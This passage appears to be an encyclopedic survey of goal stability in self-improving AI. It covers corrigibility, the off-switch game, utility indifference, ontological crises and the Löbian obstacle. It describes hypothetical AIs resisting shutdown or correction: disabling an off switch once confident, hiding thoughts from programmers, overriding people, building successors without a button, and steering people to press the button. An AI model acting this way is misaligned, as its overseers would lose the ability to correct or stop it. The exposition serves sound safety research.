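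The AI would tell interference from legitimate causes by using a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky conceded that this rule seems to invalidate everything, because every chain of causes goes back to a time before there were any minds, when nothing was valid or invalid. He answered that the rule would then also invalidate itself and any reason to apply it. He admitted to being "slightly shaky" on this part and hoped that a finished AI could correct him. In practice, the AI would judge each part of its philosophy by the rest, as people do. This can expose an isolated error but may miss one that has spread through the whole philosophy.

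In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard objected to this dependence on judgement. He complained that the institute's design recommendations used "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without rigorous standards for any of them, so the programmers or the AI would have to supply the meanings. A wealthy organisation could therefore follow the recommendations and still build an AI that served the organisation's narrow interests. He added that the book's definition of Friendliness required an AI already intelligent enough to analyse most human minds, and left the programmers to choose the values that would guide it until then.

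The objection is strongest against causal validity semantics. Everyone can see that "frqendly" is a mistake because they know the intended word, but programmers who disagree about whether a moral principle is a mistake have no agreed answer to check it against. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, acknowledged that the institute's newer theory had removed the ambiguity of these terms, but still thought that it failed to specify the values that would guide the AI's development before the AI was intelligent enough to apply the theory.

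### Unity of will and its exceptions

Yudkowsky hoped that the programmers and the AI would usually reach the same decisions, a condition he called unity of will. The AI would expect most disagreements to shrink as both sides learned more, and it would value cooperation. A young AI could therefore accept a correction it thought was wrong, note its disagreement and plan to revisit the question when it was more mature.

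The AI could even help restrict its future self. It might later come to believe that it should hide its thoughts from the programmers, either because they are about to damage it or because it has malfunctioned. The present AI can judge that a malfunction is more likely and more dangerous, and so help build safeguards that its future self cannot defeat. These safeguards would sometimes prevent justified concealment, but the AI would accept this because a malfunctioning future self would also think itself justified.

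But unity of will has exceptions. Yudkowsky expected an open dispute if a human life were immediately at stake, or if the programmers attempted a change that could permanently damage the AI's Friendliness. The AI also cooperates only if it believes it is more likely to find the right goal with the programmers than without them. It could have trouble distinguishing a drastic correction by mistaken programmers from one by programmers who have finally noticed a serious error.

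### When there is nothing left to learn

The AI in these examples listens because the programmers know something that it does not. This reason weakens as the AI gets better at predicting them. Suppose the tree-growing AI already knows its programmers well enough to be certain that they will object to the dead trees. It can take the objection into account before anyone speaks, so hearing it changes nothing. The Bayesian Boundary is the point at which the AI can predict everything its programmers would say. The AI may still be uncertain about its target then, but asking them will not reduce the uncertainty, because their answers give it no new information.

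The off-switch game is a simple model of the same difficulty. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, introduced it in 2016. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, who knows which. The robot thinks the probability of +10 is 0.6. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, the person will allow the action only if it is worth +10, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person knows what they want and the robot is unsure.

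People make mistakes, however. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e), and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better than acting only if

e < 1 − p.

The robot will wait rather than act only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At p = 0.6, it will wait for a person who is wrong up to 40 per cent of the time. If it studies people until p reaches 0.95, it will no longer wait for a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time, because acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5. If the person could interrupt the action, the robot would now have a reason to disable the switch.

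Yudkowsky later named this the problem of fully updated deference, in an article on the reference site Arbital. Builders may know more than an uncertain AI does about its true goal, but that may not be enough to make it accept shutdown. The AI may prefer to learn everything it can by observing them and then pursue the goal itself. After that, it has no further reason to defer. The 2001 design is open to this problem. In that design, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI could find the reasons behind an anchor by scanning the programmer's brain. After a complete scan, the AI would learn nothing new from the programmer's objections.

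If the AI's probabilities are right, overriding people does no harm on average, since the AI does so only when it is more likely to be right. But the builders' errors may have affected those probabilities too. If the builders wanted a habitat for birds, and the AI considers only living trees and standing trunks as possible goals, their objections can make it more confident in one of two wrong answers. Bayes' theorem cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that the AI never considered. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to allow for things it knew it did not know, which would give it a reason to listen for longer. The AI would still have to estimate how much it could learn by listening, and that estimate could also be wrong.

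### Corrigibility

These problems led researchers to look for an AI that would accept correction even when it expected to learn nothing from it. *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* (Marquart, 2017) describes this aim through the work of Benya Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI. The AI should have no incentive to deceive its programmers, even if its goals are flawed and it could get away with the deception. An AI that tries to deceive them and fails does not meet this standard.

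Nate Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the requirements in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. A corrigible AI tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. When it rewrites itself or builds new systems, it preserves people's ability to correct it.

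This last requirement is essential for a self-improving AI, which could obey its own off switch and still build a successor that has none. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat corrigibility as an open problem of delegation. The first agent has complete control over which successor it builds, but the successor may be far more intelligent and will normally have an incentive to resist changes.

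Soares and his co-authors studied a small version of this problem, called the shutdown problem. The AI should shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. If shutdown scores lower than normal operation, the AI has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If it scores higher, the AI has a reason to press the button itself. Their main proposed solution, utility indifference, adds a bonus that makes the two scores equal.

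Let N be the expected utility of normal operation if nobody presses the button, S the expected utility of shutting down if someone does, and q the probability of a press. The bonus for shutting down is N − S, so the AI's total expected utility is

(1 − q)N + q(S + N − S) = N.

The AI's expected score no longer depends on the probability of a press. If N is 100 and S is 0, the AI gets a bonus of 100 for shutting down, so it gains nothing by changing only the chance of a press.

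An indifferent AI has no reason to keep the button working, either. A successor without a button is worth as much to it as one with a button, so it will leave the button out if that saves even a little effort. The AI also plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It might start an industrial process that becomes dangerous if the AI shuts down halfway through, because that possibility doesn't affect its score.

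The formula can even restore the AI's incentive to get the button pressed, because N averages only the cases in which nobody presses it. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, so that N is 50. If the AI arranges for people to press the button whenever the project is going to fail, only the successes remain in the average, and N rises to 100. The 2015 paper concluded that none of the proposals it examined met every requirement.

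Two proposals from 2025 make stronger claims. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent may prefer a good hour to a bad hour, but has no preference between an hour and a year. Thornley proved that an agent that meets this condition and some others ignores the probabilities of different running times when it chooses a plan. Resisting shutdown would take resources it could use for its task, and would bring only a better chance of a longer run, which it ignores. The proof assumes that the agent already has these preferences. Whether training can reliably produce them in a highly capable system is an empirical question. The agent may still object to changes in its other preferences, though people could shut it down and train a replacement.

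Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, addressed a broader set of requirements in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. His agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. The scores are in strict order of priority, with the task last, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobedience. Nayebi proved that the agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where it cannot observe everything. He extended the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, which addresses the requirement about successors. If the agent has learned its scores with small errors and plans slightly imperfectly, the theorem limits the probability of a violation but does not reduce it to zero.

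The guarantee assumes that builders can teach the AI what deference and low impact mean to within a known error. They would no longer need to describe everything people value, but these concepts may also be hard to specify. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent altered by an attacker will ever violate the requirements, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

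Putting deference first avoids the problem of full updating, because the AI's obedience no longer depends on having something to learn. But this means it will also obey harmful corrections that it fully understands. The AI of 2001 might refuse to let its programmers destroy its good goals, but a strictly deferential AI would let them, or anyone else who gained their authority over it, do so.

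## Keeping a goal's meaning when the AI's model of the world changes

An AI's goal refers to things in its model of the world, such as trees or people, and a self-improving AI will replace that model when it finds a better one. If the new model no longer contains the things the goal refers to, the goal can fail even though nobody has changed it. This failure is called an ontological crisis, after "ontology", the set of things that a model treats as existing. Copying and error correction can preserve every character of the goal, but they can't determine what its words refer to in the new model.

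An agent that guards its goal perfectly has the same problem. The realistic agent described earlier uses its present utility function to judge every change, but that function takes as input states of the old model, which the new model doesn't contain. The agent therefore cannot score its plans, or even the possible repairs to the function. It could go back to the old model, but it would then make worse predictions.

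In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) described a tension between improving a world model and retaining a goal. In his example, an AI built to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven encourages compassion and church attendance until it gains a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark also suggested that an AI might come to find its goal banal and subvert it, much as people use contraception to subvert the reproductive "goal" of their genes. This argument is weaker than the soul example because people never adopted their genes' goal as their own. The soul example assumes only that an AI pursues its goal and learns that part of it refers to nothing.

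### An AI that makes diamond

The standard illustration uses a goal that seems easy to define. In the version from *ontology identification*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, programmers want an AI to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Their AI models the world with classical physics, in which atoms are basic objects, and its utility function measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

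The AI then learns quantum physics, in which the basic objects are fields. If the function still counts basic carbon atoms, every plan scores zero, because the new model has none. A person would probably decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and go on making diamond. The article calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it.

The result can be stranger if the AI can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. It still has to explain the results of quantum experiments, and its simplest explanation may be that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the output to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world that contains the computer, and its actions in the real world would be unpredictable.

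Even the sensible repair requires deciding whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and the old definition did not mention neutrons. A function written for one representation of diamond would also fail if the AI found a more efficient one, which may happen long before it discovers what lies beneath quantum fields.

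### De Blanc's translation method

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposed a way to carry a utility function from one model to another. Its models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's possible actions and readings stay the same when the model changes.

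The method searches for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can count as 70 per cent one old state and 30 per cent another. A second map, which de Blanc wrote as φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, but it may not be an exact inverse of φ. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states φ maps it to, weighted by their probabilities.

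De Blanc chose the maps so that each model could imitate the other as closely as possible. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. It can do the same in the other direction, and it can compare the sensor readings that the two models predict. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the quantity to minimise is

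D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

with the first two terms summed over all actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For distributions P and Q it is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when they match. D here also adds up the divergences for all starting states. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrices in his printed formula do not fit together.)

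He tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

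### Two old states and three new ones

A small version of the tree-growing AI example can be calculated by hand. In the AI's old model, a tree is either living, with utility 1, or dead, with utility 0. A camera reports "green" for 80 per cent of living trees and 20 per cent of dead ones. In the new model, a tree is growing, dormant or dead, and the camera reports "green" for 80, 50 and 20 per cent of these respectively. The only action is to wait an hour, which changes nothing in either model.

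Suppose φ counts growing trees as living, and both dormant and dead trees as dead. The return map sends "living" to growing, and "dead" to dormant or dead with a probability of about one half each. A dormant tree mapped there and back is therefore still dormant only about half the time, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the total. A dead tree adds the same amount, bringing the total to 1.39. The camera terms add 0.22 because the old model now predicts too few green readings for dormant trees, and 0.05 for the comparison in the other direction. The final total is 1.66.

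| How φ counts a dormant tree | Misfit (lower is better) | Utility of a dormant tree |
|---|---|---|
| Living | 1.66 | 1 |
| Dead | 1.66 | 0 |
| Half living, half dead | 2.26 | 0.5 |

Two maps tie for the best fit, but they disagree completely about the value of a dormant tree. The AI would refuse to clear ten dormant trees to make room for three growing ones under the first map, but would do it under the second. The method gives no reason to prefer either map. De Blanc's search also found several local optima in the corridor, which are maps that no small adjustment would improve, although he did not report an exact tie.

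Better evidence can break the tie in the wrong direction. If the camera reports "green" for only 40 per cent of dormant trees, counting them as dead gives a misfit of 1.52, against 1.85 for counting them as living, so the AI will clear them. The builders wanted living trees, and dormant trees are alive, but the method matches states by how they look and behave in the old model, not by what the builders meant by "living".

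Colthurst (2013) made a related objection to de Blanc. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, then learns that the line has a hundred. If each old position becomes a block of ten new ones, the last ten positions all have the same utility, and the agent has no reason to go beyond the first of them. A commenter pointed out that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic and could smooth out these steps. But Colthurst's main point still holds. The agent needs preferences about how to extend its preferences, for instance towards smooth or simple utility functions, and its designers have to supply them.

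De Blanc called his own method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offered it to start a discussion. It demonstrates that translation is possible in principle, but the tie shows that a good fit between two models can still fail to settle the important decision.

### Why human values are exposed

Human values mostly concern things that people infer rather than observe directly. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls these latent variables. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy would not be satisfied by false evidence that the stranger is happy. But "happy" gets its meaning from that person's model of other people, which may be wrong. The essay's extreme case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model will contain no ghosts for the value to refer to.

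Most values are less vulnerable than that. Demski and Garrabrant observed that everything people value belongs to high-level models, which contain objects such as tables and chairs. People can therefore keep their values when their understanding of atoms changes. Learning about quantum mechanics, for example, did not require parents to stop loving their children. Demski and Garrabrant left open the harder case, in which the high-level model itself changes.

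Such a change could affect the meaning of "person". If an AI describes minds as collections of abilities, it has to decide which collections count as persons. Chimpanzees can plan and have some empathy, but they lack recursive language, so any new definition based on abilities also determines how much chimpanzees matter. The same question would arise for uploaded or partly merged minds.

The everyday idea of "consent" is vulnerable in another way, because it assumes a difference between informing people and manipulating them. An AI that could predict how someone would respond to every possible wording of a request might find no sharp boundary between the two, only a range of wordings with different effects. It could get a "yes" to almost anything and still satisfy a definition of consent that people wrote with less capable persuaders in mind.

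Tegmark thought the only programmable goals sure to stay well defined were physical ones, such as an arrangement of particles or a quantity of energy, and he knew of none that would also be desirable. Goals may not need to be that precise, since people act on vague concepts every day. But people do so mostly in familiar situations, and an AI reshaping the world would create many unfamiliar ones.

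### Pointing at the world

One approach is to have the goal refer to something outside the AI, as in Yudkowsky's external reference semantics, so that the AI can discard a bad definition of diamond without discarding the goal. The AI still needs a way to identify the target. Describing it as "whatever causes pictures of diamonds" is ambiguous because a camera and a forger also cause such pictures, so the programmers would have to specify which cause they meant.

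The AI could ask its programmers when the new model leaves a choice, as it does with dormant trees. This is probably the best protection in ordinary cases, but the AI must be able to find its programmers in the new model. If it identifies them by a description that no longer applies, the change of model has also made it unclear whom to ask.

Abram Demski, replying to *The Pointers Problem*, argued that a general formula for matching two models should not decide how a goal is translated between them. People have often found that something they valued did not exist, and have revised their concepts in response. In his view, the AI should learn which revisions people endorse on reflection. In the tree example, this would rule out counting dormant trees as dead, whatever the camera shows. This approach makes the translation part of learning human values, so errors in value learning would carry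 over into the translation.

### Do capable learners form the same concepts?

The problem would be much smaller if capable learners tended to form the same concepts. The new model would then usually contain something close to "tree" or "person", and the AI would only have to find it.

*Natural Latents* (2025) makes a theoretical case for this. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the information two parts of the world carry about each other, and that can be identified from either part alone. A tree's species is a rough example. A botanist can identify it from any single leaf and, once she knows it, learns little more about one leaf by studying another. The paper proves that an old theory's concept is guaranteed to translate into a new theory if and only if it meets these two conditions. The guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly,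 and somebody still has to find out which concepts qualify. "Species" may well qualify, but nobody has shown that a concept like "consent" does.

The experimental evidence concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if the models have different designs or learned from different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging towards.

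Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger and colleagues re-examined it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence, and corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the correction itself can produce this disappearance, so overall convergence remains an open question.

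Other results are less encouraging. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. The trained models were similar mainly in how they processed inputs, not in how they reasoned. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related concepts clustered reliably in three of four models, but true synonyms did so in only one. This suggests that the models had learned more about which words occur together than about what the words mean, though four models are too few to settle it.

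Even similar representations would not be enough to transfer a goal from one model to another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity does not determine what a representation is about. Two models might each have an internal state that responds to both diamonds and convincing fakes. These states would match perfectly, but a goal attached to them would reward fakes as well as diamonds.

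Some methods try to locate the right concepts directly inside the AI's model. Programmers could write a search for the structure they expect, such as objects bound to four similar objects, and run it again whenever the model changes. This requires a model that people can read well enough to know what to search for. Another approach would train a program to find human concepts automatically, using people's answers to a narrow set of factual questions. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the puzzle of where the program would get information about human values if finding the concepts depends on understanding them, since the factual answers were chosen to leave that information out. It might come from built-in assumptions, such as a preference for simple translations, but those could be wrong in the cases that matter most.

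These experiments compared models that people had trained separately, and none followed one system as it rewrote itself. They give some evidence about an AI that trains its successor from scratch, because the successor is also a separately trained model. They give weaker evidence about an AI that redesigns how it represents the world, because much of the measured similarity comes from the models' shared design, which a redesign could remove. A self-improving AI would also need a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

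## Proving that a rewritten AI will pursue the same goal

A self-improving AI could avoid accidentally altering its goal if it changed its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. A proof covers every case its axioms describe, whereas tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try. Proof would also prevent a tiny risk of error in each rewrite from adding up to a large one over a million rewrites, provided that the axioms are true and the AI checks every proof correctly.

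### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked this idea out in detail. He named his design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine also refers to itself by reasoning about its own code.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for ways to improve the whole machine. It works from axioms, statements it may assume. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources each instruction uses, what the builders know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. They also define the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

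The proof searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, and tries to prove that running it now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

This condition stops the machine from accepting the first small gain, because the machine keeps searching while it leaves its code alone. Suppose the present code would be worth 100 if it never changed, and a candidate would be worth 110. If the machine would otherwise find a rewrite worth 130 next week, and the delay would reduce that value by 5, leaving the code alone for now is worth 125. The statement about the first candidate is then false, so the machine can't prove it and keeps searching. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, relative to its resources and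 its initial search strategy.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and proving that even a small change is worthwhile would be difficult. Suppose a Gödel machine that grows trees considers a faster routine for recognising them in camera images. Proving that the new routine takes fewer steps may be simple, but the machine has to prove that switching to it raises expected utility in its real surroundings for the rest of its lifetime. That proof requires axioms about cameras, forests and anything else that might affect the result.

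Searching for a proof also takes a lot of computation. If each line of a proof offers ten choices, there are 10^50 possible proofs of 50 lines. Schmidhuber's searcher does better than listing them all, because it tests short programs that write proofs and can therefore find a long but repetitive proof quickly. He accepted that a machine can't benefit from an improvement if it lacks the resources to prove that the improvement is useful. Some improvements couldn't be proved useful even with unlimited resources, since Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

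Schmidhuber was not troubled that a Gödel machine can't use improvements it can't prove, because he thought people could not do much with them either. But people often adopt improvements based on good evidence, without a proof. A Gödel machine that can't find proofs stays as it is, which protects its goal, but a rival that accepts new code based on benchmark scores would improve faster.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

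An AI's successor is worth building partly because it will think of actions that the original AI would not, so the original cannot predict and check every action in advance. Vingean reflection is reasoning about such a successor without knowing its exact future outputs. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a greater intelligence will do.

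Deep Blue's builders knew that it searched for winning moves, although they could not list those moves in advance. The reference article *Vingean reflection* turns this into a rule for AIs that reason in formal logic. An AI that builds a successor should mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". It tries to prove that, for every action, if the successor takes it, the goal is achieved, rather than proving that the successor will plant an oak on Tuesday and that planting an oak is good.

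MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper in which Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares treated this kind of reasoning as one part of making an intelligence explosion safe. Researchers at MIRI already knew that the obvious approach to it fails.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had found the failure while studying the simplest case, in which an AI approves a successor almost identical to itself. They called such AIs tiling agents, because each generation repeats the pattern of the last, including its goal. Yudkowsky announced the work in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

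The argument needs a few symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | The formal system in which both AIs reason: some axioms, and rules for deriving theorems from them |
| G | The statement that the goal is achieved |
| a, b | Statements that the parent takes action a, or that the successor takes action b |
| φ | Any statement |
| → | "implies" |
| □φ | The statement that T proves φ |

T must include at least Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. This is enough to express statements about programs and proofs, because any text can be encoded as a number.

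The parent takes an action a only if it can prove a → G, meaning that the action would achieve the goal. The successor follows the same rule for its own actions. Now the parent considers launching the successor. It knows the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G. To conclude that the goal will be achieved, the parent needs one more step:

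□(b → G) → (b → G).

In words, if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve it. This looks trivial to anyone who trusts T. But the parent has to prove it within T, for every action that the successor might take, and a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 gets in the way:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

A consistent T can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. The parent can trust the successor's judgement about an action only if the parent can itself prove that the action achieves the goal. The parent would have to check the successor's possible decisions one at a time, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor.

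If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the Löbian obstacle is its consequence for an AI building another AI like itself.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the short proof of Löb's theorem to identify the assumptions behind it. The proof uses a self-referential statement ψ, constructed so that T proves ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Roughly, ψ means "if T proves this statement, then φ".

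1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. A proof of ψ yields a proof of the equivalent statement □ψ → φ. T can establish this, so T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
3. If T proves ψ, it can also prove that it does. So T proves □ψ → □□ψ.
4. Anyone with proofs of both □ψ → φ and □ψ can combine them into a proof of φ. So T proves □ψ → □φ.
5. Together with the first line, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
6. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
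7. From the last two lines, T proves φ.

The argument holds even if T has no flaws and the successor is trustworthy. The parent may know with certainty that the successor reasons correctly and still be unable to use that knowledge.

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) gives an absurd example of a machine that can't trust its own proof system. The machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same system as the machine. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement A, which would permit the machine to act. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it can't conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the whole proof and check every line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

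The builders can easily fix that case by changing the machine's rule so that a proof that A is provable permits any action that a proof of A would permit. This works because the machine still approves each action. A successor that acts for itself is harder to handle because the machine must approve all of the successor's future judgements at once.

### Successors with weaker axioms

A parent AI can avoid the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor uses. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from showing that whatever it proves is true, but T₁₀ can show this about T₉. An AI that reasons in T₁₀ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₉.

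The successor can approve only a T₈ version, and after ten generations the AI uses T₀ and can't approve any version that acts on proofs in T₀. Builders could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and allow a million rewrites, but they would have to choose the limit in advance. Logicians can extend the sequence of systems by numbering them with infinite ordinals, but the number of rewrites would still be finite because every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

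The successors could still be faster and better at finding proofs, but each would have a weaker logical system than its parent. It could not prove some things that its parent could, including the soundness of its own system.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gave two constructions that avoid this decline. Each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of logical strength. Weaver called the constructions clever but thought they had a "nonstandard flavor". "Nonstandard" is a technical term here, and the procrastination paradox is the easiest way to see why it matters.

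### The procrastination paradox

One thought experiment has an endless series of AIs, one for each day. Each can press a button or leave it to a later AI, and the goal is only that one of them eventually presses it. Every AI does nothing if it can prove that a later AI will press the button, and otherwise presses it.

Suppose each AI can prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Monday's AI reasons that Tuesday's AI will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. Because it trusts Tuesday's proofs, it concludes that a later AI will press the button in either case, so it does nothing. Every later AI reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button, although each has proved that a later one will.

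*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports the general result, which Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had proved. If every formal system in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next system is sound, then the systems have only nonstandard models. A model is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic is the ordinary whole numbers, while a nonstandard model also contains extra "numbers" larger than all of them. In a nonstandard model, it can be true that someone presses the button on day n even though n is one of the extra numbers and that day will never arrive.

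Full trust along an infinite line of successors therefore requires axioms that are false of the ordinary numbers. A deadline removes the paradox, because the AI on the last day can't leave the task to a successor, but a deadline would be strange for a goal such as looking after humanity. A goal that loses value with delay also gives each AI a reason to act sooner.

Fallenstein found another solution that requires less trust. It uses an infinite sequence of systems that are all true of the ordinary numbers, in which each proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for some goals. Suppose the successor's system proves that the AI will never cut down a living tree, but the AI cuts one down on some particular day. In a fully formal model, the successor's system can verify that the tree is cut down by calculating what happens up to that day. It would then prove both a statement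 and its opposite, which a consistent system can't do.

The same reasoning fails for the statement that the AI will eventually plant a tree. If the AI never plants one, no single day refutes the statement, so a consistent system might still prove it. A line of AIs could thus lack good grounds to expect that the useful work will ever get done, but still have good grounds to trust one another never to do certain harmful things, which is more important for a safeguard.

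### Replacing truth with something weaker

Weaver's own repair changes what the AI tries to prove by adding a notion of assertibility to the formal system. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. If φ holds, the system can derive that φ is assertible, but it has no general rule for deriving φ from "φ is assertible". With such a rule, a sentence stating that it is not itself assertible would lead to a contradiction.

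Without that rule, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. The builders then let the machine act on a proof that a statement is assertible just as it would on a proof of the statement itself. This handles cases that simpler repairs miss. For example, a machine might prove that either A is true or A is provable, without being able to prove either one. Both alternatives should permit the actions that A permits. In Weaver's system, A is assertible in both cases, so the machine may act.

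Weaver needed nested layers of assertibility to handle successors that act on their own. The first AI takes an action if it can prove that the action makes it assertible that it is assertible, and so on for κ₁ layers, that the goal G is achieved. Its successor follows the same rule with κ₂ layers, where κ₂ = κ₁ − 1. When the first AI relies on the successor's proof, it adds one layer, which gives the κ₁ layers its own rule requires. The successor can approve a third AI with κ₃ = κ₂ − 1 in the same way, and the sequence of successors never ends.

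An ordinary whole number eventually reaches zero if it keeps going down by one, so the κs can't all be ordinary numbers. Any finite part of the line of AIs works if κ₁ is large enough. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. The level of trust still falls from one AI to the next, but nobody has stated where it starts. Weaver thought the problem as posed probably has no standard solution.

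He also mentioned the cruder remedy of letting the second AI think but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. If the component that approves actions never changes, the AI does not need to prove anything about a new one. But any faults in that component also remain, and the AI can't improve it.

Ahrenbach approached the obstacle through logics of belief. The standard one assumes that a rational agent never believes a contradiction, and that when it believes something, it believes that it does. Ahrenbach pointed out that if such an agent can think about sentences that mention its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to it, with "the agent believes" in place of "T proves". Since the agent believes that it holds no contradictory beliefs, the theorem implies that it believes a contradiction. He proposed two logics with weaker axioms that avoid this result. A parent AI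 would still need some positive reason to think its successor is right, and avoiding contradiction does not provide one.

### Trust in probabilities

All these agents deal in certainties, whereas a practical AI would have to act on probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked in 2013 whether probability could also weaken the logical limits. They looked for a way to assign a probability P(φ) to every statement φ, including statements about P itself, so that the assignment describes itself correctly:

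if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

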